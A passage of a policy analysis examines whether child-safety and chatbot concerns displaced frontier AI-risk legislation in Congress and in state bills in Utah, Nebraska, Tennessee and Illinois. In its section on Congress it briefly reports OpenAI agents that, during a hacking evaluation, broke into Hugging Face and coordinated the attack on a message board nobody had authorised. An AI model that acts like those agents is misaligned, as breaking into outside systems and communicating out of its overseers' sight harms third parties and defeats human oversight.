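| Hawley and Blumenthal | GUARD Act, October 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 |
| Cruz and Klobuchar | Take It Down Act, introduced in 2024 | Senate talks on catastrophic risk, 2026 |
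| Schiff | SAFE KIDS Act, June 2026 | MONITOR Act, December 2026 |
| Bores (New York) | Chatbot bill, 2026 | RAISE Act, 2025 |
| Maroney (Connecticut) | Companion rules in SB 5, 2026 | Whistleblower rules in SB 5, 2026 |

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that proposed licences for advanced models and protections for children. Sewell Setzer died five months later, so the chatbot deaths cannot have created their interest in either subject. Their evaluation bill would require developers of the most advanced models to join a federal testing programme before release. They introduced it a month before the GUARD Act, but that order does not show that they moved from frontier risk to children, because the framework already covered both.

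The others do not follow a common sequence. Bores sponsored a frontier bill first, while Cruz, Klobuchar and Schiff first sponsored bills on present harms. This fits poorly with any account in which politicians abandoned catastrophic risk for child safety. But it does not show that attention to one subject helped the other, because legislators who specialise in technology sponsor many bills about it and some overlap is inevitable. A stronger test would be whether sponsors of frontier bills are more likely to take up child-safety bills than, say, data-centre bills.

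Overlap also makes displacement possible, because a senator's staff time is limited. The work was more divided in California, where Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243.

### Congress before and after the July break-in

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The main House proposal on frontier models began as a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the draft's safety requirements (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The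 draft defined catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. A federal version would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while most chatbot laws would probably have survived. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the preemption, although the Alliance praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk.

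A frontier harm occurred the next month. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Hugging Face reported the breach in mid-July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). By the next day, major news outlets were covering it, including ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

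Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national standards for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft on the same subject seven weeks earlier, so the break-in can at most have affected the bill's timing and some of its details. Illinois legislators had also passed SB 315 before news of the break-in became public.

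The link is much firmer from September. On the 16th, ten House members of both parties wrote to their leaders asking them to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur". The announcement, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), ties the letter directly to the attack on Hugging Face. In a letter published by ARI (2026) the same day, signatories including Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which are better known for their work on children and families, cited the summer's incidents in asking the Senate for binding frontier standards. They said that child chatbot rules also deserved attention, but did not include them among their minimum demands.

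*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were already negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

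After the election the House proposals became stronger. On 19 November Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs justifies the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments" and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trahan also revised the FRONTIER Act in November, though Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

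*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both bills with Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. SAFE AI would put government testers inside the companies and could limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of SAFE AI's measures would not apply for 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long wait given the pace of AI development.

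Trahan's proposals before and after the summer give a rough measure of the change. In June she supported a draft that overrode state frontier laws. By December she was sponsoring a bill that left stronger state laws in place and gave the government power to stop a release. The break-in is a plausible cause, since the sponsors cite such incidents. But by then the Democrats had also won the midterm elections, and Trahan no longer had to agree on a text with Obernolte.

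No federal frontier bill has passed, but the sequence fits Birkland's research on focusing events better than it fits displacement. Frontier risk gained attention in Congress after a visible incident of its own, while alarm about chatbots continued. The lack of a comparable incident to show legislators may therefore have held back its advocates in 2024 more than competition from child safety did.

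### The G7 and Britain

International texts indicate that governments and companies were giving less prominence to several kinds of risk at once, in favour of growth and adoption, rather than shifting their attention from catastrophe to present harm. The G7's 2025 statement left out both biological threats and deepfake fraud, although the group's 2023 code of conduct had included testing for biological threats. Kraus also points to a voluntary agreement on AI and elections that technology companies signed at the 2024 Munich Security Conference. It expired at the end of that year, and there was no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference.

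Britain's change was more selective. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, the institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its 2023 plans had included bias and misinformation. The new remit separated security from social policy and treated both catastrophic weapons and crimes against children as security issues.

This is limited evidence for a common cause rather than for displacement. A G7 statement commits its members to little, and they could have added a paragraph on deepfakes without taking time from anything else.

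### What a bill count leaves out

A bill count gives SB 1047 the same weight as a copied bill with no chance of passing. It would also show California doing better in 2025 than in 2024, even though SB 1047, the 2024 bill, was stricter. It doesn't measure effort either, since a sponsor who spends a year negotiating adds as much to the total as one who files a bill just to issue a press release.

A bigger gap is that trackers can't count bills nobody wrote. In a December 2025 order, President Trump threatened legal challenges to state AI laws but said that federal preemption should spare child-safety laws. Brennen thinks this may have affected which laws states enacted, but notes that child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway. If a legislator considered a frontier bill that winter and chose a chatbot bill instead, one would have displaced the other, and no tracker would record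 the switch. Interviews with legislators and their staff would be better evidence.

The clearest sign of displacement in 2026 is a cancelled committee session, which doesn't appear in the counts either. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had scheduled the session to vote on AI legislation before the August recess. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Child-safety bills cleared committee on 5 August, and by September Cruz was working on catastrophic risk with Klobuchar and Thune. Child safety therefore seems to have taken some weeks of committee time from frontier legislation shortly before an election. It is unclear whether an earlier session would have produced a bill, since the senators still had to agree on how much power to give the government.

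## Bills that joined catastrophic risk to child protection, and how the White House treated them

In early 2026, legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois introduced joint bills, each of which would have given AI companies duties on both catastrophic risk and child safety. The four bills shared much of their wording, so they allow a closer comparison than counts of unrelated bills. If the selective-blocking hypothesis is right, the catastrophic-risk provisions should have disappeared and the child-safety provisions should have become law. The catastrophic-risk provisions did disappear from the Nebraska and Tennessee bills, but none of the four bills became law, even in reduced form.

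### The fight over state AI laws

The White House put pressure on state legislators after failing to get Congress to override state AI laws. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a ten-year moratorium on such laws to a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who has long campaigned for online child safety, negotiated a shorter and narrower version but withdrew her support a day later. IAPP links her reversal to a letter from 130 organisations. They had noticed that the compromise exempted certain state laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that laws protecting children might fail to meet. Cruz would not remove the phrase. Blackburn said that until Congress passed protections of its own, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On 1 July the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

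The moratorium would probably have blocked New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later. Concern for children therefore helped preserve the states' power to regulate catastrophic risk, though the 99 senators must have had more than one reason for their votes.

A second attempt in Congress failed later in 2025, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify laws for the task force to consider. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which thinks preemption is a job for Congress, points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and that the challenger must prove each law unconstitutional.

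Many people in the states misunderstood the child safety exception in Section 8 of the order. According to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center, the exception limits only what the president's advisers may recommend to Congress and does not stop the task force from suing over a state law that protects children. The commentary accuses David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, of misleading Republican governors on this point. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state research commission in Tennessee, also wrongly states that the order "makes an exception for child safety protections" in preempting state regulation.

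The mistake gave legislators a reason to add child-protection provisions to a frontier AI bill, because they could expect those provisions to protect the bill. Tanya Storer, who sponsored Nebraska's bill, told a committee that it complied with the order because states could still set rules concerning minors, according to Unicameral Update's *AI safety regulations considered*.

### How the two halves fitted together

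All four bills relied on published safety plans, as SB 53 does. HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), also defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does.

Under the bill, a "child safety risk" must be material and foreseeable, and must involve chatbot behaviour towards a minor that would be considered to have intentionally or recklessly caused death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress if a human had done the same. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether software can intend anything. But the standard is high, and a chatbot that keeps a lonely child talking for six hours a day might never meet it.

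The bill also defined a "covered risk" as "a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk", and would have prohibited developers from making misleading statements about either. Companies would have had to publish summaries of both kinds of risk assessment before releasing a new model, and report both kinds of incident to the state within 15 days. The bill would also have protected employees who reported safety concerns.

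The reporting duty went further than Adam's Law because it would have required a company to tell the state about a child's death if its chatbot's behaviour met the definition. This is the clearest textual evidence for rechannelling, since it would have extended a frontier-style duty to child safety.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) went further by requiring a single "public safety and child protection plan". Its findings cite warnings from industry experts to justify the catastrophic risk requirements and "recent events" to justify those on child protection.

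| Bill | Sponsor | Plans | Companies with child-safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Doug Fiefia, Republican | Two | Frontier developers with $500 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Tanya Storer, Republican | One | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Jason Zachary, Republican | Two | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue |
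| Illinois SB 3261 | Mary Edly-Allen, Democrat | One | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue |

The last column matters more than the number of plans. Utah's bill would have covered OpenAI but probably not Character.AI, whose app Setzer and Peralta had used. The other three bills could apply to much smaller companies. Utah's penalties were stricter, at up to $1 million for a first violation of either kind and $3 million for later ones. In Nebraska and Tennessee, a chatbot provider risked only $50,000 per violation, while a frontier developer risked $1 million or more.

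The catastrophic-risk and child-protection halves of these bills shared procedures but did not depend on each other. A company could assess the risk of self-harm without assessing the risk of a biological weapon, and the bills did not require it to look for causes common to both. A legislature could therefore delete either half and still have a workable bill.

### Utah: HB 286 and HB 438

Fiefia, a first-term representative, opened his case for HB 286 with the death of Adam Raine. He told a House committee that OpenAI had rushed to release the model Adam used because it wanted to keep up with a competitor, and that "a teenager paid the price", according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*. No court has tested that account, but it gave legislators a reason to address child protection and catastrophic risk in one bill, since pressure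 to release models early is also a standard argument for frontier regulation.

Fiefia said he had already removed a mandatory third-party audit from the bill. He described the child protection plan as the more restrictive part of what remained, because other states did not require one. TechNet, a trade group that had also opposed California's SB 243, objected that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical requirements for frontier models. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

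On 12 February the White House sent the leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo opposing HB 286. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no further explanation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had not suggested any changes that would make it acceptable. The memo did not cite the December order, which directs officials to identify laws, not bills.

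Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, gave the closest thing to a public explanation. He said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", according to PYMNTS's *Utah Becomes Site of Last Flashpoint Between States and the White House* (2026). That worry is reasonable for some frontier rules, such as those on securing a model against theft, but it does not apply to a plan for keeping chatbots from harming children. The White House could have asked Fiefia to keep only that plan.

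Other Republicans fought back. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* quotes Governor Spencer Cox calling it "preposterous" for the federal government to tell Utah to back off. The Child First Policy Center, a local advocacy group, put up billboards in Salt Lake City aimed at Sacks. Fifty Republican state lawmakers from around the country wrote to Trump in defence of state bills that dealt with "risks at leading AI labs" as well as harm to young people, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). HB 286 still died on 6 March, when the session ended, without a full House vote. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center blamed the memo, saying it had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

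Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, dealt only with companion chatbots. It would have required age checks, annual reports from operators, and hourly reminders to children that they were not talking to a human. Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with it. The Better Utah Institute records that the House passed it 68 to 1 on 20 February, eight days after the memo about HB 286. Its Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader to whom the White House had addressed that memo.

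The Senate nevertheless rejected HB 438 on 5 March, by 15 votes to 12. According to an AI-written summary of the debate by Citizen Portal, opponents feared that its definition of a companion chatbot would also cover tools for education and mental health. Senators were voting on the fifth substitute text, and the fourth was dated the same day. The bill also proposed moving the state's AI office to another part of the government and extending Utah's privacy law to chatbot operators, so senators could have had reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to protecting children.

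This result fits poorly with the selective-blocking hypothesis. The White House had attacked the joint bill but, as far as is publicly known, not the chatbot bill, and both failed. HB 286 might have failed in the Senate even without the memo.

### Nebraska: LB 1083 and LB 1185

On 9 February, three days before the Utah memo, a Nebraska legislative committee heard Storer's joint bill, LB 1083, and Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, which dealt only with conversational AI. Nobody testified against either bill.

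LB 1083 and LB 1185 had quite different supporters. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists the Secure AI Project, a non-profit concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, alongside Mothers Against Media Addiction, the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. The Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists Google, the Omaha chamber of commerce and Tech Nebraska, an industry association.

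LB 1185 requires operators to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and to take reasonable measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and it protects the original developer of a model from liability for what other companies build with the model. Tech Nebraska praised both limits. The committee approved the bill 8 to 0. On 24 March senators added it to LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data that the committee's chair had made his priority. LB 525 passed 49 to 0 on 10 April, and the governor signed it four days later, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026).

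On 18 March the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology firms, sent Storer a letter opposing the joint bill, LB 1083 (CCIA (2026)). Six days later the committee voted 7 to 0 to send the bill to the full legislature with an amendment that replaced its entire text with another senator's chatbot bill, LB 939.

The substitute would have barred minors from chatbots with humanlike features and imposed a fiduciary duty on companies, a legal obligation to put users' interests ahead of their own. Users and parents could have sued for $100 to $10,000 per incident. The substitute reached the floor on the day senators added the milder LB 1185 to LB 525, and it died when the session ended on 17 April.

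Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to Nebraska lawmakers to push for changes. It isn't clear whether they asked for this amendment or whether the committee had its own reasons. Nebraska is the most literal case of a child-safety text replacing a frontier text, because the replacement kept the same bill number. Legislators did not pass the replacement either. Of the state's two surviving chatbot proposals, they passed the one that Google supported and that private citizens could not enforce. How burdensome a bill's obligations were seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it concerned children or catastrophe.

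Storer has since proposed a study of how Nebraska should address AI risks to public safety, a subject the committee removed from her bill.

### Tennessee: HB 1898

The evidence of White House influence over a bill's text is strongest in Tennessee, because the sponsor described it in public. HB 1898, the companion to SB 2171 in the Senate, had passed three House panels without a vote against. On 6 April NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, urged a Senate committee to reject what it called a sweeping regulation. The next day Ken Yager, the Senate sponsor, told the committee that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment to "delete some portions of the bill". He said he was making it "at the suggestion of the White House". Yager explained that the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer and now covered "only chatbots".

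The State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) summarises the rewritten text, which the House adopted on 16 April. LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026) summarises the earlier version, and comparing the two shows what the sponsors cut and kept.

| Cut | Kept |
|---|---|
| Public safety plans for catastrophic risk | Child safety plans |
| Published assessments of frontier models | Published assessments of child safety risks |
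| Reports of lost control, stolen models and mass casualties | Reports of child safety incidents within 15 days |
| Quarterly summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Use of third parties to assess child safety risks |
| Penalties of up to $3 million for frontier developers | Penalties of up to $50,000 for chatbot providers |

The right-hand column lists frontier-style duties rewritten to cover a different harm. The summary still uses wording from the old text, defining a child safety risk as one from "a frontier developer's foundation model", so the rules might not have covered a chatbot built on a smaller company's model at all.

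Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project was still defending the bill on 14 April, when he told Tennessee's AI advisory council that the White House had reviewed it and the sponsors had incorporated its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He also argued that the bill fitted the federal exceptions for child safety. NetChoice had argued that some provisions of the unamended bill fell outside those exceptions.

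The bill failed despite the concessions. On 15 April the Senate sent its version back to committee. The House passed the narrowed bill 94 to 0 the next day, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records, but the Senate took no further action before the session ended.

Other chatbot bills did little better in the same session. TACIR reports that two of them became requests for a study, including SB 1493, which would have made it a felony to train an AI in ways that might encourage suicide. The only one that passed with binding rules prohibits chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental-health professionals. The White House's intervention explains why HB 1898 lost its frontier half, but probably not why the rest failed. Tennessee's senators appear to have been reluctant to regulate chatbots at all that year.

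### Illinois: SB 3261

In Illinois the frontier provisions passed but the child-safety provisions did not. Edly-Allen introduced SB 3261 on 3 February under the same title as Tennessee's bill. Representative Daniel Didech's House version included third-party audits, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*. The Senate sent SB 3261 to a subcommittee on AI and social media in mid-February and by mid-May had only extended the deadlines for a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

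The same two legislators then got SB 315, the frontier law with annual audits, through the legislature. They presented it as a protection against catastrophe, not as a measure for children. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Schweikert of Capitol News Illinois quoted Didech on "the most catastrophic risks that advanced AI systems pose". The House passed the bill unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and criticised the president and Congress for not passing a similar law.

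Illinois legislators had a joint bill available but passed a law that covers only catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier AI rules need child-safety provisions to pass. They may have thought that children's rules would do better in separate bills, or that the joint bill had too many opponents. The sponsors' public statements don't make clear which.

### Comparing the four outcomes

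| State | What happened to the joint bill | Frontier rules passed | Narrower chatbot bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Died without a floor vote after the White House memo | None | HB 438 failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska | Committee replaced its text, then it died | None | LB 1185 became law within LB 525 |
| Tennessee | Sponsors cut the frontier half, House passed the rest, Senate did not | None | Two became studies, one limited law passed |
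| Illinois | No vote by mid-May | SB 315 | Child-protection plan not included in SB 315 |

Republicans control the legislatures of the three states that passed no frontier rules, and Democrats control the legislature of the one that did. The White House has far more influence over Republican legislators, who may want the president's endorsement or fear losing it. Pritzker could present signing the law as a rebuke to Trump. In Florida, where Republicans also control the legislature, the Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but the House speaker refused to bring it up, saying he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

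Illinois also differed from the other three in passing its frontier rules separately. Since both the party in power and the form of the bill differed, the comparison can't show which made the difference. A Republican state that tried a bill on catastrophic risk alone would be a useful test.

Most bills fail anyway. About one in seven of the chatbot bills introduced in 2026 became law. If the four joint bills had the same chance, and each state decided independently, all four would fail about 54% of the time. The states' legislative sessions were also short. Utah's ended on 6 March, 22 days after the memo arrived, so opponents could defeat the bill just by delaying it.

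The four cases are closer to a single proposal introduced in different legislatures than to independent proposals. The Secure AI Project promoted the bills in at least three of the states, and the texts share a source in SB 53. Comparing the texts is more reliable because the wording hardly varied, but a single weakness in the proposal could have contributed to every defeat.

The evidence that the White House selectively blocked frontier duties is therefore mixed. Yager's statement is direct evidence that it wanted them out of one bill and would accept child-safety duties in their place. In Utah, however, it opposed the whole bill. The trade associations that fought the joint bills objected to the child-safety duties as well as the frontier ones. NetChoice, for instance, complained about the burden on both chatbot providers and large developers.

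### The charge of smuggling

Critics accused the sponsors of using children to get frontier regulation into states that would otherwise have refused it. *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the partisan conservative newsletter The Dossier, makes this charge and calls the child-safety language in HB 286 "window dressing" for a bill copied almost word for word from SB 53. It reports that Encode AI, which had also campaigned for SB 53, gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign on 14 January, days before he introduced the bill. It also reports that the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist, and traces both groups' funding to donors associated with effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risk.

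The bill's text supports part of this. Most of HB 286 does follow SB 53, and a legislator concerned only with children would probably not have written a bill that covered OpenAI but not Character.AI. The timing fits too, because chatbot deaths had become national news and the December order seemed to protect laws about minors.

"Smuggling" is a poor description, because the sponsors concealed very little. The statement that launched the bill, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, names both groups, says the bill covers risks "to children and to public safety", and says child-safety groups helped draft it. The titles of the Tennessee and Illinois bills mention public safety before child protection. The statement can fairly be criticized for not explaining who funded the groups, though few launch statements do.

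Fiefia replied that protecting children online is an area where people "should be able to find common ground", whatever their views on wider AI policy. He also sponsored HB 438, which did nothing about catastrophic risk, and this makes his concern harder to dismiss as a pretext. His supporters made the same accusation against the White House. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) argues that the White House misled people by promising to spare child-safety laws and then attacking a Republican bill in Utah before any law in California or New York. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* adds that the bill met conditions Sacks had set for good regulation.

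The promise was less firm than the first of these arguments suggests, given what section 8 covers. The White House could also argue that most of HB 286 was not about child safety. But it could have made that distinction in February, and instead it called the bill "unfixable".

The campaign's polling deserves more suspicion than its drafting because it combined two issues. The launch statement reports that 90% of Utah voters supported requiring developers to have protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Someone who cared about only one of those aims could still agree. The figure is evidence that the combination was popular, but not that voters wanted the part about critical risks.

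### Trading child safety for preemption

In March 2026, while the state bills were failing, the White House went back to Congress with its National Policy Framework, which offered child-safety measures in exchange for preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The framework called for more parental control over children's privacy, screen time and exposure to content, according to a story carried by ArcaMax, and for "commercially reasonable, privacy protective" age checks, as quoted by Semafor. Republican leaders in the House were already hoping that month to attach preemption to a package of online-safety bills that Democrats might support, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026).

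Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, published her own AI framework in March. The Dossier complained that the framework's language was very similar to that of the state bills. By June she was leading negotiations with the White House. Axios reported on 8 June that the two sides were discussing preempting some state AI laws in exchange for the administration's support for bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. The package would include the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act and the App Store Accountability Act, according to *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

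Her position was consistent with the one she took in 2025, when she objected to blocking state laws before Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act, because the June deal would have passed that act. Concern about children had helped to preserve state frontier laws in July 2025, but under the June deal, Congress might have preempted some of those laws in exchange for child-safety laws, depending on the final text.

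That would have been very direct displacement, and it could have happened without anyone losing interest in catastrophic risk. By contrast, the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given legislators worried about catastrophe something in return for preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* explains that the draft paired preemption with federal transparency rules and third-party audits.

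Neither exchange has become law. The children's package that the House passed on 29 June left out AI preemption. Politico reported that a compromise between the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee had also made the package's standards a minimum, so states could adopt stricter protections for children. An earlier version had cleared the committee in March on a party-line vote.

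## What campaigners, funders and companies did with child safety

Most of the groups that worked on frontier risk took up deepfakes or chatbots but kept campaigning on frontier models as well. It is harder to tell whether alarm about chatbots led them to move staff and money from frontier risk to child safety. Federal lobbying reports give one total per quarter and a list of bills, so a group that spent nearly all its time on a chatbot bill could file the same report as one that raised the bill in a single meeting.

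### What the groups worked on

| Group | Frontier risk | Children or deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Backed SB 1047 and SB 53 | Backed Utah's joint bill and Adam's Law |
| Future of Life Institute | Pause letter in 2023, statement on superintelligence in 2025 | Campaign against deepfakes in 2024 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Opposed overriding state frontier laws in 2026 | Backed the Take It Down Act in 2025 |
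| Secure AI Project | Backed SB 53 | Backed joint bills in 2026 |
| Common Sense Media | Signed a letter for federal frontier standards in 2026 | Backed AB 1064, a ballot measure and Adam's Law |

Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a teenager in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Its work on chatbots was therefore partly a return from frontier risk to the kind of harm it began with. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) lists Encode among the supporters of Adam's Law who wanted a stronger bill.

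The Future of Life Institute and ARI both appear to have kept their original causes. The Institute campaigned against deepfakes in 2024, but in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. In its September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI put frontier standards ahead of rules on children's chatbots.

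The Secure AI Project is the best example of rechannelling, because it promoted child protection in bills that also covered catastrophic risk. In Tennessee, it was still defending one of these bills a week after the sponsor had cut the half on frontier risk. For at least that week, a frontier-risk group was spending time on a bill that dealt only with chatbots.

After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, a few people who worried about catastrophic risk recommended working for the groups that had fought it, including the children's organisations Fairplay and Common Sense Media. Others replied that most child-safety campaigning does more harm than good. It is not known how many people followed the advice.

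Election money is just as hard to divide between the two subjects. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that ARI's president, Brad Carson, runs with a former Republican congressman. One of the first candidates it supported was Marsha Blackburn, who had campaigned for children's online safety and helped to defeat the moratorium, so helping her could serve both causes. Leading the Future, on the industry's side, had much more to spend. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that it had disclosed raising more than $75 million by the spring and claimed a total of $140 million.

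### The campaign against social media

The children's groups had been organising long before the first chatbot lawsuit. Fairplay was founded in 2000 under a different name, and Common Sense Media in 2003. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023.

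The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* came out in March 2024, seven months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Other researchers dispute how much of the rise these technologies explain. But the book gave parents and legislators a short list of rules to ask for, including no social media before 16 and no phones in schools. That year, California passed a law restricting phones in schools.

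Newsom signed Adam's Law and 12 other child-protection laws on the same day. One of the others bars social media companies from offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16, the age in Haidt's rule. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that another allows penalties of up to $1 million per child against large social media companies whose negligence harms children. Weeks earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it deliberately designed features to addict children.

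Legislators and campaigners themselves linked chatbots to social media. In *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, published by his office, Senator Steve Padilla justifies the chatbot bill by citing "the consequences of our inaction towards the dangers posed by social media". Mothers Against Media Addiction, which parents launched in early 2024 to campaign on phones and social media, also supported the bill. Some bereaved families joined the campaigning later because of chatbots. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) describes a letter from such parents asking the leaders of two Senate committees for strict safeguards, just before one of the committees took up the GUARD Act.

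Children's groups had their own reasons for opposing the moratorium. Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, by a teenage advocate, bases its case against the moratorium almost entirely on fake nudes and companion chatbots, and says AI's dangers are "not some prophecy for tomorrow".

This is strong evidence for independent growth. But AB 1064 explains better than the social media campaign why California's chatbot law includes independent audits, which frontier-risk campaigners also want.

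### AB 1064

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, in February 2025, with Common Sense Media's support. The bill covered many kinds of AI product for children, including companion chatbots. It would have required developers to classify their systems by risk, under the supervision of a new standards board, according to her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a board of nine experts and a consumer label giving each product's purpose, data sources and risk level.

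The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 12 on 2 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act (AB 1064)* reports that this version of the bill required developers to register, label, assess and audit their products. The bill also banned companion chatbots for children and the "social scoring" of children, allowed fines of up to $25,000 per breach, and let families sue.

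These provisions look more like the European Union's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk and bans social scoring, than like SB 1047, which did neither. The audits in AB 1064 therefore probably came from ordinary product regulation rather than from frontier-risk campaigners, although both bills would have needed independent people able to test AI systems.

The Senate then removed much of the bill, including the audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, the amendments removed provisions and products that had drawn opposition. Common Sense Media and its allies attributed the cuts to the state's budget problems. Cost is a good reason to drop a new state board, but a weaker one to drop audits of private companies. The bill that reached Newsom in September dealt only with companion chatbots. Operators could not offer one to children if it was foreseeably capable of behaviour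 such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, or putting a child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a general chatbot could comply with the bill only by excluding everyone under 18. Its best example was weight-loss advice, which might help one teenager but encourage another's eating disorder, with no way for the chatbot to distinguish between them. The objection has some force because the bill's requirements depended on what a chatbot could foreseeably do. A general model can produce almost any kind of text, so a company could take sensible precautions and still be unable to meet that standard.

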